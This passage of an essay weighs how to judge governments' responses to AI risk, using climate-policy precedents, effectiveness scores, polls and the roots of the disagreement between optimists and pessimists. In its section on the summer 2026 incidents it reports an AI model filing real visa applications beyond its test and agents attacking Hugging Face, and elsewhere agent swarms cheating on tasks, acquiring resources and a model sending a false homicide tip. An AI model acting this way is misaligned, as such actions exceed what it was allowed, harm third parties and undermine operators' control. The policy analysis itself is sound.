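The tracker calculates a country's overall rating by averaging the ratings for its targets, then averaging the result with the rating for its policies. If a country falls between two categories, it gets the poorer one. For example, if a country's targets are in the top category and its policies are in the fourth, "Highly insufficient", the average falls between the second and third categories, so the overall rating is the third, "Insufficient". Even after rounding down, the country's good targets raise its overall rating one category above the rating for its policies. The tracker gives no warming range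 for the overall rating, because that rating combines different elements.

An evaluator of AI policy could separate its ratings in the same way. One rating would cover the protection people in Britain need, wherever the models come from, and the other would cover Britain's share of a worldwide effort. AISI's free testing tool would count towards Britain's share, much as climate finance does.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Governments agreed on a temperature limit in the Paris Agreement but have agreed on no equivalent for AI. Emissions also add up across countries, so asking what would happen if every country behaved like Switzerland is informative. The same question is less informative for AI, because 190 governments could act well and still achieve little if the United States and China failed to act.

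### Little latitude on the aim, more on the means

A court has also judged whether a government's response to a global danger was adequate. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that weak climate policy endangered their health. The Court ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. The vote on that point was 16 to 1, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024).

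The judges gave states little freedom over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but wide freedom over how to reach those goals. They justified the stricter treatment of goals by citing the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about the stakes, and the states' existing commitments to carbon neutrality. They also repeated an older rule that courts must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. State capacity therefore mattered mainly to the choice of means.

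The Court listed five things it would check. The table adds a possible AI equivalent for each and what governments had done by early December 2026.

| What the Court checks | AI equivalent | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A date for carbon neutrality and a quantified limit on emissions until then | A declared tolerance for severe AI risk, with a date | Governments missed their Seoul pledge to identify thresholds |
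| Intermediate targets | Dated steps, such as a share of frontier models tested before release | The EU and New York have dates for companies' duties, but not for any level of safety |
| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | Public reports on whether the risk is falling | International panels describe the risk, but do not track countries' progress |
| Targets kept up to date with the best evidence | Regular revision of the rules | The EU added a ban in 2026 and postponed other duties |
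| Timely, appropriate and consistent action | The same | The United States revoked an order in 2025 and issued a narrower one in 2026 |

Switzerland had set too low a target and then missed it. Its law required a 20% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although its government had cited evidence in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut 25–40%. Swiss emissions in 2013–2020 averaged about 11% below the 1990 level. The Court said it would assess the five requirements as a whole, so one shortcoming would not necessarily put a state in breach.

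The argument for judging aims strictly is weaker for AI. Governments have never agreed how much AI risk to accept, and experts disagree far more about AI than about the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Aims are also harder to quantify. The OECD article on AI under uncertainty notes that we may know AI systems can assist with some cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much they will increase the number or severity of attacks. An evaluator who borrows the Court's approach can therefore fault a government for declaring no aim, but has much less basis for faulting one whose aim is looser than the evaluator would like.

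The Court's list did not end the dispute in Switzerland. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the Court's judgments, reviewed the case in September 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the committee strongly welcomed the new Swiss climate laws and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice", but it kept the case open. Greenpeace Switzerland's *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* said the country still had no credible carbon budget compatible with 1.5°C. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* still listed compliance as in progress in April 2026. The judges had allowed a carbon budget "or another equivalent method", which left room to argue about what was equivalent. A requirement that AI developers undergo "independent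 testing" would leave similar room for argument.

### Credit and remaining danger in one number

Political scientists who study environmental treaties have tried to measure a government response against both what would have happened without it and the best possible result. They call the rules and institutions through which states handle a shared problem a regime. Helm and Sprinz (1999) propose this score:

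$$E = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{counterfactual}}{\text{optimum} - \text{counterfactual}}$$

A score of 0 means the regime made no difference, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything a perfect regime would have. Treaty targets are a poor choice of optimum because the states that negotiate them can choose easy ones, and meeting those would then look like success.

Helm and Sprinz tested the score on a 1985 agreement to cut sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, in Europe. Emissions then fell sharply in Eastern Europe, but this may have been because its economies collapsed. So their project asked officials, environmental campaigners and academics in ten countries what emissions would have been without the agreement. They also asked a specialist on the whole region, and averaged the answers where they differed. The estimated cut without the agreement was 41%, the actual cut was 49%, and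 the optimum was 62%, which gives a score of 0.39 when calculated from unrounded figures. The optimum depended on an assumption about how damage grows with pollution. Under a simpler assumption, the optimum was 76% and the score fell to 0.24, although emissions and the experts' answers were the same.

To apply the score to AI, suppose developers test 55% of frontier models with outside experts before release. All figures in the table are invented.

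| Assumption | Actual | Counterfactual | Optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies would have tested many models anyway | 55% | 40% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Companies would have tested few | 55% | 10% | 100% | 0.50 |
| They would have tested many, and some models are not worth testing | 55% | 40% | 70% | 0.50 |
| They would have tested many, and most tests only delay useful products | 55% | 40% | 50% | 1.50 |

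The first two rows are equally safe, since 45% of models reach the public without an outside test in both. The counterfactual changes only how much credit the government deserves, so someone worried about the danger should look at a different part of the formula from someone judging the ministers. For this reason, *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, by Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, describes an earlier version that measures separately whether the regime mattered and whether it solved the problem. Separate measures are more useful for most purposes, because a single score of 0.5 could mean a large improvement that leaves a large gap or a small improvement that leaves a small one.

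The last row represents the view that governments have done too much. Helm and Sprinz gave a score of 1 to countries that cut emissions by more than the optimum, but someone evaluating AI policy this way could not distinguish over-regulation from an optimal response. It is better to leave the score uncapped and report anything above 1 as possible over-regulation.

According to Hovi and colleagues, the political scientist Oran Young objected to the method in general because the counterfactual is hard to estimate and people will always disagree about the optimum. He also warned that a regime could score well while its side effects left society worse off. This objection matters for AI, since a testing rule could reach its target share of models while driving small developers out of business. Hovi and colleagues reply that every way of judging a regime depends on a contested idea of success,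 and that no critic has offered a better way to estimate what would have happened without the regime. They add that a poor estimate can still show the direction of change if the error stays about the same.

In the AI example, suppose the share of models tested rises from 55% to 70%. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if the counterfactual is 40%, and from 0.5 to 0.67 if it is 10%. But the counterfactual may change too. If the summer's incidents had frightened companies into testing more models without any government involvement, raising the counterfactual from 40% to 60%, the score would stay at 0.25 and the government would deserve no extra credit for the increase.

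The share of models tested is also an output, so even an accurate score would not show whether the tests made anyone safer.

### Average, minimum or threshold

An evaluator who has scored a government against all four standards may want one overall verdict. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on each standard for three invented countries. A higher severity score means less remaining danger, and 50 means the danger is just tolerable.

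| | Country C | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Precedent | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Expert recommendations and pledges | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Capacity | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Severity threshold of 50 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Country C has the highest average, but it is the only country whose people face an intolerable risk. It acted early, took much of the advice it received and did most of what it could, and its scores for these outweigh its score for severity. As with the categories in a national rubric, different weights could reverse the ranking. D overtakes C if severity counts for more than a third of the total and the other standards share the rest equally. But if C had scored 100 on the other three standards, severity would have to count for more than half for D to overtake it. Unless severity has all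 the weight, an average always lets a country make up for danger with higher scores on other standards.

Averages also depend on how the evaluator converts each standard into points. There is no natural rule for how many points a 32-month delay deserves, or for comparing those points with points for a kept promise. Averaging makes more sense when the items can replace each other, as two overlapping testing programmes can.

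Using the minimum prevents a strong result from hiding a weak one, but it gives C and E the same low rating. E acted slowly by historical standards, but its people are the safest of the three. Being slower than past governments is a poor reason to call a safe country's response inadequate.

The minimum is more useful within the severity standard, where protection can depend on several measures working together and the weakest one limits the value of the rest. If a country tests models thoroughly but has no power to stop the release of a dangerous one, its safety depends on whether developers agree to hold that model back.

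The third method first checks whether the remaining danger is tolerable, then uses the other standards to explain the result. C fails that check, and its high capacity score suggests that its government could have done little more, so the remedy is probably help from abroad or an international agreement. If its score had been 20, the remedy would be to put pressure on its ministers. The expert checklist shows which measures are still available, and precedent shows whether ordinary politics is likely to produce them in time.

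This is the best of the three methods because it keeps a question about danger separate from questions about merit. But it gives the most weight to the size of the risk, which evaluators know least about. For example, the median AI expert's forecast puts the risk above the British limit for risks to the public, while the median superforecaster's does not. Evaluators should therefore state the verdict for a range of risk estimates, such as "inadequate if the chance of death from AI is above 1 in 10,000 a year".

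An evaluator who uses only a threshold on danger can also never conclude that a government did too much, since a ban on all AI would easily pass. The evaluator therefore has to apply a cost-benefit test as well. A response can then fail because it leaves too much risk or because its costs are too high, and a badly aimed response can do both.

The European Court instead assessed its list as a whole, without weights or a minimum. This suits judges, who must give reasons and whose decisions other judges can follow in later cases, but it works less well for a published scorecard because readers could not check how the evaluator reached the total.

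### Who may set the standard

All of these methods require someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. Elected governments have the best claim to make that decision, because they can weigh safety against growth, medicine and liberty, and voters can remove them. But a government that chooses its own standard can choose one it already meets.

Judges can correct for this, though their authority to do so is disputed. The Court found Switzerland's climate policy inadequate even though Swiss voters had rejected a stricter law in a 2021 referendum. According to Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, the Court anticipated criticism by saying that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of the electorate". The applicants' claim also involved people who could not vote, since later generations will live with the emissions. Similarly, a decision in Washington about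 an AI model affects people in Lagos who have no vote there.

Judge Eicke, who dissented in part, feared that courts were ill-equipped to check whether states kept their climate targets in line with the best evidence (Strasbourg Observers, 2024). That concern applies more strongly to AI, where the evidence changes within months. Verfassungsblog notes that the Court itself stressed its secondary role and the need to respect democratic decisions. The Court took its long-term goal largely from commitments that governments had already made, and the climate tracker likewise adopted the Paris limit. Neither had to decide for itself how much risk to tolerate, but anyone who judges AI policy still does.

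Experts can estimate the danger and say what a measure would achieve, but they have no special authority over how much danger to accept in return for which benefits. An AI researcher who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high may be right, but their research does not establish that.

Opinion polls, most of the recent ones American, show roughly what the public would accept. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a 2026 survey, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May nearly eight in ten registered voters called it extremely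 or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

These results are evidence against any claim that the American public thinks its government has over-regulated AI. They are less useful for choosing a standard, because "too little" leaves the comparison unstated. One respondent may have been thinking of extinction, and another of job losses or electricity bills.

Survey questions are more informative when they mention a tradeoff. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Almost anyone who accepts that ordinary laws apply to AI could agree with that. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, including 79%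 of Republicans. That shows a preference for safety over speed, but the question did not specify how much slower, so the survey cannot show whether people would accept a delay of ten years or only a month.

Americans also doubt that their government can regulate AI properly. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, reports a Fox News poll in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to do so. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says such doubts have grown, because the share who were confident fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. Sampling error could explain a three-point change.

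People can want more AI regulation and still expect the government to do it badly, because the first view is mainly about danger and the second is about the government's capacity. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. The change probably reflects who was president, so polls about capacity may partly measure approval of the people in office.

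A reasonable division of labour is for elected governments to declare how much risk they will tolerate, for experts to estimate whether the remaining risk is within that limit, and for polls to show whether the limit is far from what people want. Someone outside the government then has to check the result. The Committee of Ministers invited Switzerland to consider an independent national body to monitor its climate policy and make recommendations. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026) offered the committee lessons on designing one. AISI would be a poor choice for that role in Britain because the government is moving it into the prime minister's department, where it would be assessing its own employer.

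## Why optimists and pessimists draw opposite verdicts from one record

In 2025 and 2026, well-informed people looked at much the same laws, institutes and summits, and some called the government response to AI risk negligent while others called it sound or excessive. They dispute some facts, but they disagree mostly about what to compare the record with, how large and how near the danger is, and what governments will do next.

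### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the most demanding standard. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that AI far smarter than people will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". By that standard, the EU's fines and Britain's testing institute earn no credit, and better versions of them wouldn't either. Bensinger and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, put it more mildly in *The Problem*, writing that the pace of AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed".

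Other pessimists think partial measures help but find far too few of them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that society's response, "despite promising first steps", did not match the possibility of rapid, transformative progress. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the summit's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who helped lead the programme that sorted 24 countries into readiness tiers, told The New York Times that "there are no adults in this room", according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a blogger's account of the newspaper's report.

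Paul Christiano headed safety at the American testing institute from 2024 to 2026. According to the introduction to his November lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

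Most defenders are people who have to run the policies. Niamh Smyth, Ireland's minister for AI, says of the EU that "the legislation is there" and that companies know what it forbids. In The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), she contrasts this with the American approach, saying "I don't think self-regulation is any regulation." The most favourable comments on Britain are about its prospects. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a Guardian journalist who thinks the prime minister could soon shape how the world responds.

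Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also take a calmer view, for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, and they oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would create single points of failure. On their view, the absence of licences for AI training, which a pessimist counts as a gap, is a sensible choice, though they do not claim that governments have done enough.

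Critics of over-regulation include much of the Trump administration. The president has called AI safety risks a "hoax", according to Parekh, and told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. His adviser Sriram Krishnan criticised European AI rules again at the India summit in February 2026 and said the United States wants the world to use its models, according to Meta.mk's *Озборн*.

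Not all free-market analysts think the federal response is adequate. John Bailey writes for the American Enterprise Institute, which has also published warnings about premature regulation. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he calls the federal response "vibe policymaking" and asks for shared standards, independent audits and a better-funded testing institute.

### Different comparisons, stages and starting points

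Smyth and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right, because she compares Europe with the United States and he asks whether anybody has the danger under control. Yudkowsky gives no credit for anything short of a shutdown, so no new fact about testing budgets or reporting deadlines could change his verdict.

Optimists tend to count what governments have adopted, while pessimists look at how rules have worked in real cases. Smyth's list of European achievements includes a "ban on high-risk systems". The AI Act places duties on those systems rather than banning them, and legislators have postponed the duties. According to Parekh, the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models in June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

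The attack on Hugging Face was the best test so far of the rules already in force. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the British research group GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. A legislature may set a high threshold to spare officials many trivial reports. But if hundreds of AI agents can break into another company without crossing it, officials will learn little from mandatory reports until an incident causes far greater harm.

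People also disagree about whether enforcement would work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies should assume an advanced model is compromised and contain it from the start. In The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS*, a columnist discussing his argument doubts that regulators can test AI against fixed standards as they do cars or kettles. Someone who shares that doubt will give little credit even to an enforced testing rule, and may prefer rules that require an off switch and limited permissions.

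Observers also differ over whether to grade how much protection a government provides or whether that protection is improving. When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed to be a minor subject for him. By late November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI officials, he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks. The Week quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who considers both. Ough says it may be to Burnham's credit that he changed his mind, but "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long".

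Anyone who judges a government's response by its trend has to compare that trend with the trend in the danger. If a government doubles the number of models it tests each year while companies triple the number worth testing, the government is improving, but the share it covers falls by a third every year. Bailey makes a similar point about the United States, where he says the governance gap "compounds" as models help write their successors.

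### How much risk, and how soon

Suppose one judge puts the risk that AI kills everyone at 1% over 20 years, and another puts it at 20% over five years. Both value a life at $10 million and think public spending could remove a fifth of the risk. If each multiplies the risk by the value of a life and the fraction of risk removed, then divides by the number of years, the first should be willing to spend up to $1,000 per person a year and the second up to $80,000. The second amount is 80 times the first because the risk is 20 times as high and the period is a quarter as long.

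The high-risk ceiling of $80,000 is nearly all of American GDP per head, so in practice any measure that works is worth buying. The example also assumes that spending is as effective over five years as over 20, which is doubtful for research. If the shorter deadline cuts the removable share from a fifth to a fiftieth, the high-risk ceiling drops to $8,000 and the gap narrows to eightfold.

Serious people hold estimates this far apart, and some have individually given very different ones. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. They also quote him, from April 2024, as putting the existential threat above 50%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above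 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, said the danger could rise sharply as early as 2027 or 2028.

If Coxon's dates are right, some laws may start too late. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. Tam writes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the audits will begin in 2028.

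The eightyfold gap does not explain opposite verdicts on present spending. Even if American public spending on AI safety is as high as $1 billion a year, the low-risk judge's ceiling is more than 300 times higher. It is more useful for that judge to ask what the next billion would buy. Over 20 years, an extra $1 billion a year costs $20 billion, which is worth spending if it prevents 2,000 expected deaths. The table shows what share of the risk the extra spending would have to remove.

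| Risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Expected American deaths | Share of the risk that an extra $1 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over 5 years | 66 million | 0.0008% |
| 1% over 20 years | 3.3 million | 0.06% |
| 0.1% over 20 years | 330,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 over 20 years | 33,000 | 6% |
| 1 in a million over 20 years | 330 | More than all of it |

A judge who accepts the method and a 1% risk therefore cannot call present spending adequate just because the risk is low. That judge must also believe that another billion a year would remove less than 0.06% of the risk. There are reasonable grounds for believing this. Public research might duplicate what companies already do, or the testing institutes might be unable to hire enough good people to use the money. Or perhaps nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe at any price, though that is a pessimistic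 view.

An optimist may also think that money will do more good later, when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones. That could be right for some research, but it is less convincing for institutions. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, points out that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern well. If they wait until the uncertainty clears, they may have too little time left to build it, whichever side turns out to be right.

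Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the calculation by rejecting the probabilities. Their position is consistent, but it means they cannot cite a low estimate to show that spending is sufficient. They have to argue from resilience, which could reasonably lead them to ask governments to spend more on defences.

### What rules cost

Low estimates of the danger affect verdicts about rules more than verdicts about research funding, because a rule can cost far more than a grant. People who think regulation is excessive usually also expect it to do a lot of harm. President Trump has said regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. In September 2026, European commissioners discussed a related worry that tougher rules might do economic and geopolitical harm if no other government followed. In both cases the expected harm depends on what rivals do, so someone who expects other countries to adopt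 similar rules will expect less harm from the same law.

Having few rules can also be disruptive. In June 2026, the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bailey reports that weeks later the government had still published no explanation of what triggered the controls or why it lifted them. Anonymous officials pointed to a way around Fable's safeguards, but less capable models that had been public since October 2025 had the same weakness.

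A critic of regulation could answer that the order was itself heavy-handed government, and that a permanent regulator would issue more like it. Bailey proposes a severity scale with a fixed response for each level, so that companies know in advance what will happen. He objects to both an arbitrary restriction and a weak institution, so he is hard to place on a single line from "too little" to "too much".

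### Whether incidents move governments

Many optimists admit that the present response is thin but expect governments to act once the danger becomes visible. In the IPS Journal article *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official and G20 negotiator argues that governments move quickly when they want to. Her examples include the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, established in 1989 to combat money laundering.

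Even Yudkowsky and Soares are less gloomy about this than their verdict suggests. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they wonder whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, but think stopping the race would be realistic if those leaders did.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, go further and argue that a crisis may be necessary. They think the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, middle powers want access more than rules, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. Rapid progress may become possible only when inaction costs too much to ignore. They do not claim that any crisis will do. They identify four conditions:

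- People have to see the event as a shared crisis and not as an isolated failure.
- Somebody needs the recognised authority to act fast.
- Institutions that can carry out decisions must already exist.
- The main players' interests must align for long enough to make reforms last.

Their three cases differ on these conditions. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the tools to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19's official death toll exceeds 7 million, yet countries mostly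 responded separately.

The worst of the three crises produced the least coordination at the time, so the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the response. The evidence that governments need a crisis before they act is also weak. All three cases began with a crisis, so they cannot show what governments do without one, and both the EU and California adopted frontier AI rules before any AI crisis.

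Chatham House published the paper in March 2026, so the incidents of that summer are a small test of it. The table lists what had followed them by early December.

| Government | Response after the summer's incidents | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A demand that developers disclose incidents, a reporting process under design, voluntary practices, subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission | Documents, under consumer protection law |
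| European Union | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Information, under the existing AI Act |
| United Kingdom | More money for AISI, an incident unit, plans for the G20 | Nothing new |
| California | Laws on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, expert proposals for new powers | Standards for registered auditors |

The American response changed most. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one Anthropic model, unable to load a practice form in a test, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. After Anthropic disclosed this and other episodes in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must report incidents immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

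The same month, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, so the visa applications would probably qualify. A separate category covers near-misses. The process gives officials a way to collect evidence before a disaster, but Congress has not required companies to use it. Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill for a mandatory off switch after the Hugging Face attack but could not attract enough support.

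California fits the Chatham House argument about existing institutions well. Legislators introduced both audit bills in 2025, before the incidents. After the incidents, the governor ordered state agencies to speed up the work and asked experts for further recommendations. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), those experts want the state to set baseline safety standards and to be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors.

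The incidents also made bans acceptable enough to propose. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September with cross-party support, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, calls the British bill the world's first in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He thinks that merely slowing development would do nothing about the extinction threat. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, was more welcoming towards calls for pacing and coordination, though he too wanted practical solutions.

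Governments responded to the incidents mostly with money, questions and voluntary schemes. An optimist can call this response proportionate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a Dublin conference that the incidents were "early warning shots" and not yet major because the systems were not yet very powerful, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). A pessimist can say that governments got a clear warning with little harm, and that only California has since passed binding AI safety laws.

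Anyone who relies on later action needs several things to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a serious warning comes before any catastrophe, a 60% chance that governments then pass strong rules, and a 50% chance that the rules work in time. The chance of all three is 24%. The numbers are invented, but an optimist should be willing to defend each of the three claims separately. The summer of 2026 supports the first claim, because warnings came, and is weak evidence against the second. It provides little evidence about the third, though it is discouraging that Anthropic's model sent its false homicide tip in July and the company did not detect it until late September.

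### Reading mixed evidence

People also interpret the same event according to what they already believe. Lord, Ross and Lepper tested this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They gave 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, summaries of two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. They varied which research method went with which result, but students on both sides still rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted, and said they were surer of their view afterwards.

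Later work supports part of this. Miller and colleagues (1993) found the same bias in how students rated evidence, but the students' views moved apart mainly in their own reports of how much they had changed, and hardly at all when the researchers compared answers from before and after. Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments and found that American liberals and conservatives favoured information that agreed with their views to a similar degree. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found that people on both sides tended to move towards the evidence they read. So mixed evidence probably doesn't usually drive people further apart, but they do rate it unfairly.

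None of these experiments concerned AI policy, but reactions to the summer's incidents follow a familiar pattern. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and see this as what their book warned about. Someone who expected little danger can see the same incidents as the result of a badly configured test.

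Some of this is reasonable. A person with good grounds for thinking a result unlikely should look harder for errors in it, as Lord and colleagues accepted. The mistake they identified came later, when people strengthened their beliefs using evidence they had already discounted or favoured because of those beliefs.

The political scientist Allan McConnell offers an explanation that doesn't assume either side is biased. In *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between* (2010), he defines a successful policy as one that achieves what its proponents set out to do. People who never shared those goals are likely to see failure whatever the result. The Paris summit may have pleased its hosts as a showcase for the French technology industry, but Russell wanted action on catastrophic risks, so he saw even a well-run showcase as negligence.

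McConnell also separates three things a government can succeed at: the process of making a policy, the programme itself, and the politics around it. The White House Accord succeeded as process, since the president got six companies to sign. Its politics are harder to judge, and as a programme it has almost no results yet, because the signatories have not settled what auditors must test. McConnell places several grades between success and failure, such as "conflicted" success, where a policy achieves some goals but faces strong opposition and repeated revision. Conflicted success describes the EU AI Act better than the usual account from either optimists or pessimists.

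The framework explains why verdicts conflict. But like scoring governments against their pledges, it favours those that set modest goals, and it does not determine which goals they should have had.

### How two judges can find their point of difference

Two people who disagree about a response can usually find out why in an afternoon, if both are willing to write things down.

1. Agree on one government, one measure and one date, and on whether the measure is announced, adopted, enforced or effective.
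2. Write down separately what each is comparing it with. If one is judging the ministers and the other the danger, they may have no disagreement.
3. Write down separately the risk, the period, the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and its cost.
4. Exchange these assumptions one at a time, then in pairs, and note when a verdict changes.
5. Name an event, with a date, that would change each person's mind.

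Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about a federal rule that would require outside tests before a company releases a frontier model. Ruth puts the risk at 1% over 20 years, thinks the rule would remove 0.1% of that risk, and expects it to cost the country $10 billion a year. Omar puts the risk at 20% over five years, thinks the rule would remove 1% of it, and expects a cost of $5 billion a year. Ruth values each life saved at $10 million, which makes the benefit $1.65 billion a year, so she rejects the rule because it would cost more than that. The table shows how her estimate changes when she adopts Omar's assumptions.

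| Ruth adopts Omar's view of | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.65 billion | $10 billion | Reject |
| The cost | $1.65 billion | $5 billion | Reject |
| The period | $6.6 billion | $10 billion | Reject |
| The cost and the period | $6.6 billion | $5 billion | Accept |
| The share of risk removed | $16.5 billion | $10 billion | Accept |
| The size of the risk | $33 billion | $10 billion | Accept |

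Ruth and Omar can't settle the probability of extinction, but the table shows that Ruth would also change her mind if she came to share Omar's view of what outside tests achieve. That is a better subject for them to discuss, because they could learn something about it from past test reports. Omar would keep his verdict even if he adopted any two of Ruth's assumptions. This follows from the very high risk he started with and doesn't show that he is right, but it means that small improvements in the evidence are more likely to change Ruth's mind than his.

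The last step guards against biased reading, because it is harder to explain away an event after agreeing on what it would mean. Several such events are due soon. British ministers are due to reply to MPs in January 2027, New York's law begins to apply the same month, and the Super Intelligence Force has promised its assessment by about the start of February. Ruth might agree now that she should have less confidence in existing rules if New York's regulators learn of a serious incident only from the press.

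When the evidence arrives, optimists and pessimists should both ask whether they would have judged it the same way if it had pointed in the opposite direction. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that telling students to do this reduced the bias in their ratings, while telling them to be fair and objective did not.
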